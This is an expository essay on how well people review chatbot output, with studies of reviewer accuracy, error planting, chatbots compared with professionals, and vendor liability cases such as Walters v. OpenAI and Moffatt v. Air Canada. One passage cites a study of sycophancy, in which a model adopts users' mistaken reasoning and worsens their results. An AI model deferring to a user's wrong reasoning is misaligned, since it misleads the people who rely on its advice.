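### Explanations that expose errors

Many chatbots explain their answers, which should make the answers easier to check but can also make wrong ones more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

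The radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step reasoning, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with the bare diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data on wrong diagnoses provide little support for that conclusion. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. With the bare diagnosis, they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the model's brief comments on the case were correct. The reasoning therefore didn't make them better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Part of the improvement probably came from the model's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit after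 adjusting for this difference, but not when they compared only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The list did the most harm when its first diagnosis was wrong, because radiologists then followed that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. The model made only four to seven errors in each format, so the percentages could easily change with other cases. But the difference between the list and the other formats is large enough to be a reason for caution when a chatbot offers a manager "five options" for a decision.

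The maze results suggest that a useful explanation needs to include something that the reviewer can check quickly and that would look wrong if the answer were wrong. A quotation from a contract qualifies, because the reviewer can look it up there. Checking three paragraphs of fluent reasoning can take as long as solving the problem, so such an explanation may not qualify.

### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

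In the later session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, so at least those seven were visible. When cancers are rare, people stop searching sooner and are less inclined to treat an ambiguous mark as a cancer. The later session also differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain the result, since the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* also describes the effect of rarity as robust against a wide range of attempts to reduce it.

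The better model in the example above produced a fault in 0.5% of documents, so its faults were about as rare as cancers in screening. Reviewers who missed 30% of its 5 faulty documents would leave 1.5 undetected, fewer than the 2.5 that bored reviewers left. But the radiologists were specialists whose whole task was to look for cancer, and an office worker who checks drafts between other duties may do worse.

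She may also become less familiar with the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that when a system rarely needs help, its users become less able to step in effectively. Programmers who no longer write the code, for example, can struggle to fix even simple problems in it.

An obvious failure can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of its code had a silent defect, which the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success may be enough to make people less careful again.

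Employers can help reviewers see errors more often by having them check only the tenth of the chatbot's output that software rates as riskiest. Reviewers then also have more time for each document. This works only if the software can identify risky output, and many agents are poor at judging when they have failed. Evans and colleagues mention that, in the laboratory, it has also helped to show people a burst of images with many targets before they search for rare ones.

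### Time, feedback and authority

Reviewers need enough time to use their skill. If it takes 15 minutes to check a job application properly, the manager with two hundred rejections needs 50 hours. If she has only a four-hour afternoon, she can spend 72 seconds on each.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that used AI to produce more work than its reviewers could handle. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

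The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company's target measured only completed changes, so managers who watched only that figure would have seen the increase in output but not the decline in review.

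The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, even though AI reviewers were now checking 84% of all changes. Perhaps the human reviewers had been doing more than necessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, so problems may appear later.

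Other evidence suggests that reviewers are struggling with volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it. That gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors, so the AI code itself may not have been the reason. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% before such agents were in use to below 30%.

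AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to adoption. AI reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review improved speed and quality, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up.

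Reviewers also need to learn when they have missed something. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as much wrong advice when they received both payment and immediate feedback. An office reviewer rarely gets such feedback, and may take its absence as evidence that her checks work.

Finally, a rejection has to stop the work. Jarmak calls a review with this power an effective gate, as distinct from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead. If software sends every letter at five o'clock unless somebody intervenes, the letters a reviewer hasn't checked by then go out as if she had approved them. An employer can test the gate by having someone reject a harmless document and seeing whether it still goes out. It is harder to test whether reviewers feel free to reject work, and Appian's survey suggests that some do not.

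### Code, a legal brief and a strategy

These conditions are much easier to meet for some kinds of work than for others. The table compares software with automated tests, a legal brief that cites cases, and a recommendation on whether a company should enter a new market.

| | Code with tests | Cited legal brief | Market recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest useful check | Run the tests | Look up each case | Confirm the facts it cites |
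| What that check misses | Faults that no test covers | Misdescribed or missing cases | Bad judgement and missing options |
| When an error comes to light | Often within minutes | Often when the other side replies | After years, if ever |

Tests make code the easiest of the three to review, but they can also make reviewers overconfident. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily noticed faulty code when checks failed, but often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A reviewer whose tests all pass therefore still has to ask what the tests don't cover, and perhaps write a new one.

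The share of errors a lawyer catches in a legal brief depends on which checks she makes. If a firm's drafts had the same mix of errors as the American court cases in LawDistrict's analysis, a lawyer who only looked up each cited case would catch at most the 53% of errors that were invented decisions. Searching the decisions for the quotations as well would raise the maximum to 73%, and she would have to read the decisions to find any that the draft misdescribed. A firm's own mix may differ, because LawDistrict counted errors that had reached a court.

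The market recommendation meets few of the conditions. A reviewer can check the size of the market and the names of the competitors, but the advice may be bad even if every fact is right. To judge it, she has to weigh the same considerations herself, which can take as long as writing the recommendation. She will get little useful feedback, because luck also affects whether an investment succeeds. Forming her own view first is probably the best protection, but it saves her little time.

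### Measuring the catch rate by planting errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the work they check. Evans and colleagues tested radiologists this way during ordinary work, using images of biopsy-confirmed cancers under fictitious names. They didn't tell a radiologist that a case was planted unless she tried to file an abnormal report on it, and they kept the planted cases out of the official results. They suggest that hospitals could use the method as a routine audit.

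A firm could do the same with mistakes its chatbot has made, because invented errors may be too easy to spot. It would put them into the normal review queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before they reach a client. Staff should know that the firm plants errors, but not which documents contain them.

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%, and find 14 genuine errors in the same period. If genuine errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were probably about 20 of them (14 ÷ 0.7), and about 6 got through. The test therefore also gives an estimate of the chatbot's own error rate, though the estimate will be too low if genuine errors are harder to find.

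Checking a random sample of reviewed work would be far less informative than planting errors. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one more would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Planted errors also have to be fairly numerous. If reviewers catch 7 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 89%. If they catch 35 of 50, the range narrows to about 56% to 81%.

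The firm should calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of error. Reviewers might catch 95% of invented cases but only 20% of misdescribed ones, and an average over equal numbers of each would overstate how many errors they catch if most of the chatbot's errors were misdescriptions. The firm should also include documents it knows to be correct, as Evans and colleagues did, to measure how often reviewers change right answers to wrong ones. During ordinary work, the radiologists in that study reported 20% of the planted normal mammograms as abnormal.

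Planting errors can raise the catch rate by making errors less rare. If 5 documents in 1,000 are faulty and the firm adds 50 more, reviewers will see faults about ten times as often and may become more alert. A brief test would therefore overstate how well they normally do. Evans and colleagues avoided most of this problem by adding their cases slowly. A firm that plants errors all the time doesn't have the problem, because it measures its reviewers under their normal working conditions. Reviewers will spend some time on documents that were never meant for a client, but will also get the regular feedback that most reviewers lack.

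## How chatbots compare with the help people would otherwise have

If a firm plants errors in 20 documents and its reviewers let 6 of them through, it still won't know whether the chatbot has made its work worse, because staff without a chatbot also make mistakes. To apply Mollick's "best available human" standard, the firm needs evidence about both the chatbot and staff working without one.

A good result in one comparison doesn't guarantee a good result in another. A chatbot might write better contracts than a lawyer and still not improve the contracts of a lawyer who uses it. The same chatbot might help a tenant no more than a search engine would, or leave her worse off than if she had asked nobody.

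### Chatbots alone against professionals

The broadest comparison of chatbots with professionals is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 assignments from people in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. Each assignment came from real work and ended in a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of them, other experts compared the professional's product with a model's, both unlabelled. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

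Models have improved quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI designed the test and sells one of these models, so an outside check would be useful. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, runs its own version, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest, but it compares the models with one another rather than with professionals.

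A win or a tie doesn't mean the work was free of errors. The graders also considered layout and style, and two experts agreed about which product was better only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, so just under 2% of all its work may have been catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't rate the professionals' worst work this way, so we can't tell from this figure who was safer.

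The test favoured the models by giving them clear instructions and all the necessary files. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, for example by leaving out where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. In an office, working out what the client wants is often part of the job, and a professional can call to ask. But the test also compared the models with professionals who were probably better than those most small businesses could hire, since OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants.

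Models that do well on whole assignments can still do badly on work that has to be complete. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on medical questions that Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had already examined. On average, a single reply cited 39.2% of the studies included in Cochrane's reviews, and the chatbots tended to pick larger trials. This may be respectable for a quick reply, since Cochrane's reviewers spend far longer on each question, but a hospital writing a treatment guideline couldn't use one reply in place of a review.

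Real patients are a harder test than written questions. In a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, before an appointment. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that clinicians watched the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, though they found one hallucination and clarified something in five cases. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out, so it can't show whether a nurse would have done better.

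### What checking does to the savings

GPT-5 finished the GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but an employer who wants someone to check the work can't save that much. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert would need if she reviewed each draft and did the work herself whenever the draft wasn't good enough. If *w* is the share of drafts that are good enough, the average time per task is

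model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time to do the work by hand.

The experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's draft. With GPT-5, whose drafts won 39% of the time, an expert would work only 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. With GPT-4o, whose drafts won 12.5% of the time, she would be slower than if she worked alone.

If experts could use 84.9% of GPT-5.5's drafts and review still took 109 minutes, a task would take just under three hours instead of nearly seven. Review would take up more than 60% of the shorter time. This estimate assumes that experts recognise every bad draft, which the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

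### Professionals with and without a chatbot

An employer usually chooses between staff with a chatbot and the same staff without one. GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, and Sánchez notes that the trial didn't test why. The doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions.

GPT-4 was more useful in another trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Their scores rose by 6.5 percentage points, but each case took about two minutes longer, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

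The way people work with the model may matter too. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of a custom GPT with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, then the AI summarized where they agreed and differed. Clinicians did better with this system than with ordinary resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. The order made no significant difference, so this trial doesn't support a rule that reviewers should always decide first.

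Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where they also outperformed the model alone. The three trials in the table used different cases and scoring, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Participants and model | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
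| 70 clinicians, custom GPT | 75% | 85% (AI first) or 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| 68 medical students, GPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | Below 77.5% |

The students probably gained most because they knew least about these diseases. An average gain can also hide new mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors became more accurate overall but sometimes trusted wrong answers.

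All these cases were on paper. The Kenyan trial mentioned earlier enrolled 9,691 real patients between April and July 2025 at Penda Health, a network of clinics where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o, which read their notes during the consultation and offered advice without being asked (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

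Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimate favoured the assistant, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant to 1 more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The assistant did improve the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But much of what affects patients' recovery happens outside the clinic.

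The clinical officers also did not follow some good advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed only about 20% of the alerts fully and ignored 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the assistant had helped her notice a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such conditions are rare, so an assistant can make a great difference to one family without changing the average outcome. The model cost about 4 cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with it. At that price, similar clinics could reasonably adopt the assistant even for a small benefit, with a clinician still making the decisions. But the trial was too small to rule out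 rare, serious harm.

### A chatbot or a search engine

Someone with no professional to ask can usually search the web. In a study that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025), 97 adults in Queensland answered questions about local health services using either the free version of Microsoft Copilot or Google. Average scores were almost the same, at 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google.

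Copilot users did clearly better than Google users on two of the eight tasks. They were more likely to name the right service for arranging aged care (84% compared with 58%), and they listed more of the conditions for a mobility allowance. Google users did better at finding a helpline number (79% compared with 64%), but that difference could be due to chance. These results somewhat support using a chatbot to gather the conditions of a benefit, but they give no reason to prefer one for looking up a telephone number.

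The scoring may have favored Copilot, because participants gained points for correct information but lost none for false information. Copilot users typically wrote answers more than twice as long, giving them more chances to score. But paid chatbots did substantially better than free ones in a preliminary test, and today's free models are probably better than those tested.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) had earlier found a similar result when people compared products. When the AI search tool was right, its users worked faster than people using an ordinary search engine and were about as accurate. They relied on it too much when it was wrong. This comparison is becoming harder to make because search engines now show AI answers too.

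Chatbots may help more when a problem is too hard for someone to solve by searching. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology questions and coding problems. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% with searching alone to just over 17%, and on many tests they came close to or surpassed the models' own results. They were still wrong more than 80% of the time, so their answers weren't safe to use despite the large improvement.

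Practical work produced more mixed results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared two groups of novices in a laboratory, one with access to a language model and one with only the internet. The group with a model wasn't significantly more likely to succeed at any single task, though by one measure it succeeded sooner at two of the five, using pipettes and growing cells. A chatbot that helps staff answer questions about a procedure may therefore not help them carry it out.

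### Why a good model may help its user little

In many tests of a model alone, researchers give it a complete case that an expert has written. An ordinary user has to describe her own situation, understand the reply and act on it, and she can go wrong at each step. Suppose she mentions the important facts 80% of the time, the model then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and she understands and follows right advice 80% of the time. The chatbot will lead her to the right decision in only

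0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 61%

of cases, though she may sometimes get there without it. If the model's accuracy rose to 99%, the result would rise to about 63%. If she mentioned the important facts 95% of the time instead, it would rise to 72%. A vendor could therefore improve its model a great deal and help her very little.

Users leave out facts partly because they don't know which ones matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a chatbot designed to draw out missing context, and 130 people found it more helpful than an ordinary one. But they judged the conversations, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot would help them make better decisions.

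Users can also pass their mistakes on to a chatbot. In preliminary results from *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), people who started with worse answers got worse advice. The model tended to adopt their reasoning instead of correcting it, and their final results suffered. A chatbot that gives the right diagnosis from a neutral description might therefore give a wrong one when a worried parent has already suggested an explanation.

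Even good advice can be hard to find in a long reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives an example from May 2026 in which ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, replied to a dizzy user without all the necessary information. The request for the missing piece came only at the end of the reply, where a dizzy person could easily miss it.

People also misread what they find. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), participants needed information about turning around, but the assistant often gave them information about a 360° turn, which would leave a person facing the same way. Many didn't notice and gave a wrong answer. Still, people working with the models did significantly better overall than the models alone.

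Because these losses depend on the user, a deployer can't estimate them from the model's score. A hospital that wants to offer patients a chatbot needs to test it with patients rather than with its own doctors, who will know which symptoms to mention.

### When the alternative is no help

The argument about access needs a comparison with people who decide alone. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* made this comparison for decisions about how urgently to seek medical care. People using ChatGPT were no more accurate than people without help, but those using a good symptom checker, an app made for this purpose, were more accurate. Newer chatbots might do better, but a charity thinking of recommending one should first look for a specialised tool.

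The participants often ignored ChatGPT's wrong advice, which limited the damage. In experiments in other settings, though, people accepted much of the deliberately faulty advice they were given.

Some randomised studies can't show whether having a chatbot is better than not having one, because every participant gets one. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people used Google's health app to prepare for an appointment. All three groups had a chatbot, and only its hidden instructions differed. The study can show which instructions work best, but not whether patients would have prepared just as well with pen and paper.

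None of these studies tracked whether chatbots improved the health of people who couldn't see a doctor. Ambrogi described a similar lack of data about people who go to court without a lawyer. An organisation that recommends a chatbot to either group is relying on a plausible argument about access, so it should collect evidence on what happens to the people it advises.

Many people who ask chatbots about their health have an alternative. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. If the chatbot wrongly reassures them, they may miss care they would otherwise have sought.

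That risk may be large. In another study that *CARE-Bench* cites, ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overstated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. In OpenAI's own evaluations, its emergency advice was correct more than 99% of the time. The results may differ because of the cases, the scoring or the version of the model. Until someone tests the same version on the same cases, a clinic has no good reason to assume that OpenAI's figure applies to its patients.

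### What error rates leave out

Comparing error rates also leaves out the protection clients get from a professional's accountability and insurance. That protection might be a good reason to choose a lawyer who is wrong in 4% of cases over a chatbot that is wrong in 3%, but it doesn't help someone who can't afford the lawyer.

Professionals are also less likely to all make the same mistake than people who use the same chatbot. GDPval can't measure this risk because it scores each task separately.

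The help people would otherwise have also differs between workplaces. Penda already audited its clinical officers' work and gave them regular feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues think this may have left less for the AI assistant to improve. A clinic without such checks might gain more from the assistant, but would also have fewer people to catch the assistant's mistakes.

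## Who bears the loss when an answer is wrong

When a professional makes a costly mistake, her client can usually claim compensation from her or her insurer. If the mistake came from a chatbot, the outcome depends on who is claiming against whom. The vendor's warning often protects the vendor when a user blames it for a misleading answer. The warning gives much less protection to a company when a customer blames it for an answer from the chatbot on its website. When a client blames a lawyer or other professional for using a chatbot, the warning tends to count against her if she ignored it.

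### What vendors promise individual users

Vendors use several clauses to limit what they could owe users. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, the company provides ChatGPT "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate. It excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses, such as profits a user loses after acting on an answer. It also caps its total liability at $100 or the user's last 12 months of fees, whichever is greater.

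Suppose a shopkeeper who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT asks it about sales tax, gets a wrong answer and has to pay a $30,000 penalty. To recover that money from OpenAI, she would have to show that it owed her a correct answer, even though she had agreed that it didn't promise one and that she wouldn't rely on ChatGPT alone. OpenAI could then argue that the penalty was a consequential loss, which its terms exclude. Even if she won both arguments, the cap on OpenAI's liability would limit her to $240, a year of subscription fees.

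The shopkeeper might also have to pay OpenAI. OpenAI requires businesses that use its consumer services, but not private individuals, to indemnify it, which means promising to cover its losses. If she passed the wrong answer on to another trader and he sued OpenAI, her business would have to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs as far as the law allows. OpenAI's liability cap would not limit that amount, because it applies only to what OpenAI owes.

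Most disputes under these terms go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. Users who don't opt out also give up the right to join a class action, though they can still use a small claims court. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover $240, so many small losses will probably never lead to a claim.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, are much better for private users. OpenAI commits to reasonable skill and care, takes responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when users accepted the terms, and lets them sue in their local courts. The $100 cap and the indemnity apply only to business use. A user could argue that OpenAI must have foreseen wrong answers, because it warns about them in the same document. OpenAI could reply that the user caused the loss by ignoring the warning.

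Other vendors' consumer terms follow the same pattern. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the November 2025 terms for EU consumers of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. None of the vendors promised accuracy, even to paying users, and all made the user liable for the output, particularly if a third party complained.

### What businesses get

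Business customers get more promises, but not a promise of accuracy, the one they would most want for consequential work. In its May 2025 business agreement, since replaced, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation. It declined to promise accurate output and made the customer solely responsible for evaluating it. Chatbot documentation normally warns of mistakes, so a wrong answer would seldom break the promise to match the documentation.

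| | Consumer terms outside Europe | European terms, private use | Business agreement, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | None | Reasonable skill and care | Matches its documentation |
| Promise of accurate answers | None | None | None |
| Cap on OpenAI's liability | $100 or 12 months' fees | No fixed sum | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
| Where disputes go | Mostly arbitration | Local courts | Arbitration |

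OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, protect companies that build on its models, and customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property. The protection doesn't apply if the customer ignored the safety features, modified the output or combined it with another company's product. A firm could therefore lose the protection because its reviewers rewrote a chatbot's draft.

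Microsoft, IBM and Google all announced similar promises in September and October 2023, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*. A vendor can cover copyright claims more easily than factual errors, because it chose the training data and can filter out copied text. The harm from a factual error depends on how the customer uses the answer. Two customers might pay the vendor the same price, but a wrong date might embarrass one, a newsletter editor, and make the other, a lawyer, miss a filing deadline.

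Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that every major business vendor disclaims accuracy. He quotes Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge, who advises customers to negotiate an accuracy warranty for their own use, partial compensation for serious errors, and a requirement that the vendor disclose known problems. Large banks have enough bargaining power to demand all of these, but most don't use it. A small firm that accepts the standard terms online has little chance of getting them.

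Products for specific professions also leave the checking to the customer. OpenAI tells clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information and not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output when making decisions about a patient. Customers of its financial products remain responsible for their own decisions.

OpenAI makes the user responsible for what an agent does on her behalf, including purchases, and for providing suitable oversight. Khater argues that such terms suited software whose operator controlled the output, and that this reasoning fails for agents. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the user has no draft to correct beforehand. But she decides how much authority to give it, and she can limit its spending or require her approval for each payment.

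### How the warnings counted in Walters v. OpenAI

A vendor's terms can't bind someone who never accepted them, but a warning may still affect that person's claim. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT eventually produced a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in what was apparently the first case of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

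The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen repeated warnings. One, directly below the text box, was that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, according to an OpenAI court filing published by Law360. AEI, an American think tank, reports that ChatGPT had also replied that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period in question. These replies were more useful than the standing notice because they concerned the answer he was about to read. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false.

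The warnings also helped OpenAI show that it wasn't at fault. The court credited the company's efforts to reduce errors and to warn users that some remained. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent facts, but the judge replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, which would have defeated his claim anyway.

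Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about vendors' liability. He adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, bringing more is pointless. But the judge relied on what the reader knew as well as on what OpenAI had written. OpenAI would have a much harder case to defend if the reader had never seen a chatbot invent anything and had refused Walters a job because of the accusation.

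In *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) doubts that courts will give disclaimers as much weight once people routinely trust chatbots. If she is right, better models could weaken vendors' legal protection, because a reader would have more reason to believe a false statement about somebody. She also expects harder cases when a false statement spreads beyond the original conversation. People who read it in a newspaper won't have seen the chatbot's warnings.

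### When a company's chatbot misleads a customer

A company that puts a chatbot on its website is in a weaker position than the vendor, because customers expect the company to know its own rules. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot said that passengers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the date of the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and then applied for the reduced fare. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

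To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's statements. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

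The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy, but Air Canada was still held liable. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. *Chatbot glitches* (Business Times, 2025), written by lawyers, recommends such links because they help users check an answer and show that the company acted reasonably. *Moffatt* suggests that a company can't count on them for protection if the answer is wrong.

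Rivers didn't decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline claimed that its contract with passengers did so but never produced the relevant clause. A prominent notice that only the written policy counted might have made it less reasonable to rely on the chatbot, but it would also have made the chatbot nearly useless for the question Moffatt asked. The tribunal also learned nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model.

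A company that has to pay a customer may try to recover the money from the vendor. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, suggests that an airline in this position could bring the developer into the lawsuit. Meghan Bridges, a litigator quoted there, calls it a "big unanswered question" whether a developer also owes a duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract.

A company's contract with its chatbot vendor may leave the company with most of the loss. Suppose a retailer pays a vendor $60,000 a year, and the chatbot promises 2,000 customers a refund of $100 each that doesn't exist. If the retailer has to honour the promise, it owes $200,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the retailer could recover at most $60,000, and without an accuracy warranty it might recover nothing. Business Times therefore advises companies to obtain vendor warranties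 and indemnities that specifically cover hallucinations.

According to Business Times, an American federal court in May 2025 allowed a wrongful death lawsuit against an AI company to proceed. The claim was that the company's chatbot had contributed to a teenager's suicide and was a defectively designed product, not merely a service. The ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot was defective. But if courts accept the argument, claimants could rely on a chatbot's design without having to prove that the company promised accurate answers.

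### Why the lawyer can't blame the chatbot

Courts punish lawyers who cite invented cases because the duty not to mislead the court belongs to the lawyer. A lawyer's contract with an AI vendor can decide whether one must compensate the other, but it can't change the lawyer's duty to the court, which isn't a party to the contract. In September 2025, Singapore's High Court sanctioned a lawyer personally for false citations generated by an AI tool. It called the failure to check them "improper, unreasonable and negligent", according to Business Times.

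The vendor's warning worsens the position of a lawyer who relied on a case the chatbot made up. She accepted terms telling her to verify the output, so she can hardly claim that she had no reason to do so. If the vendor had guaranteed that every case was real, she could at least argue that trusting the tool was an understandable mistake.

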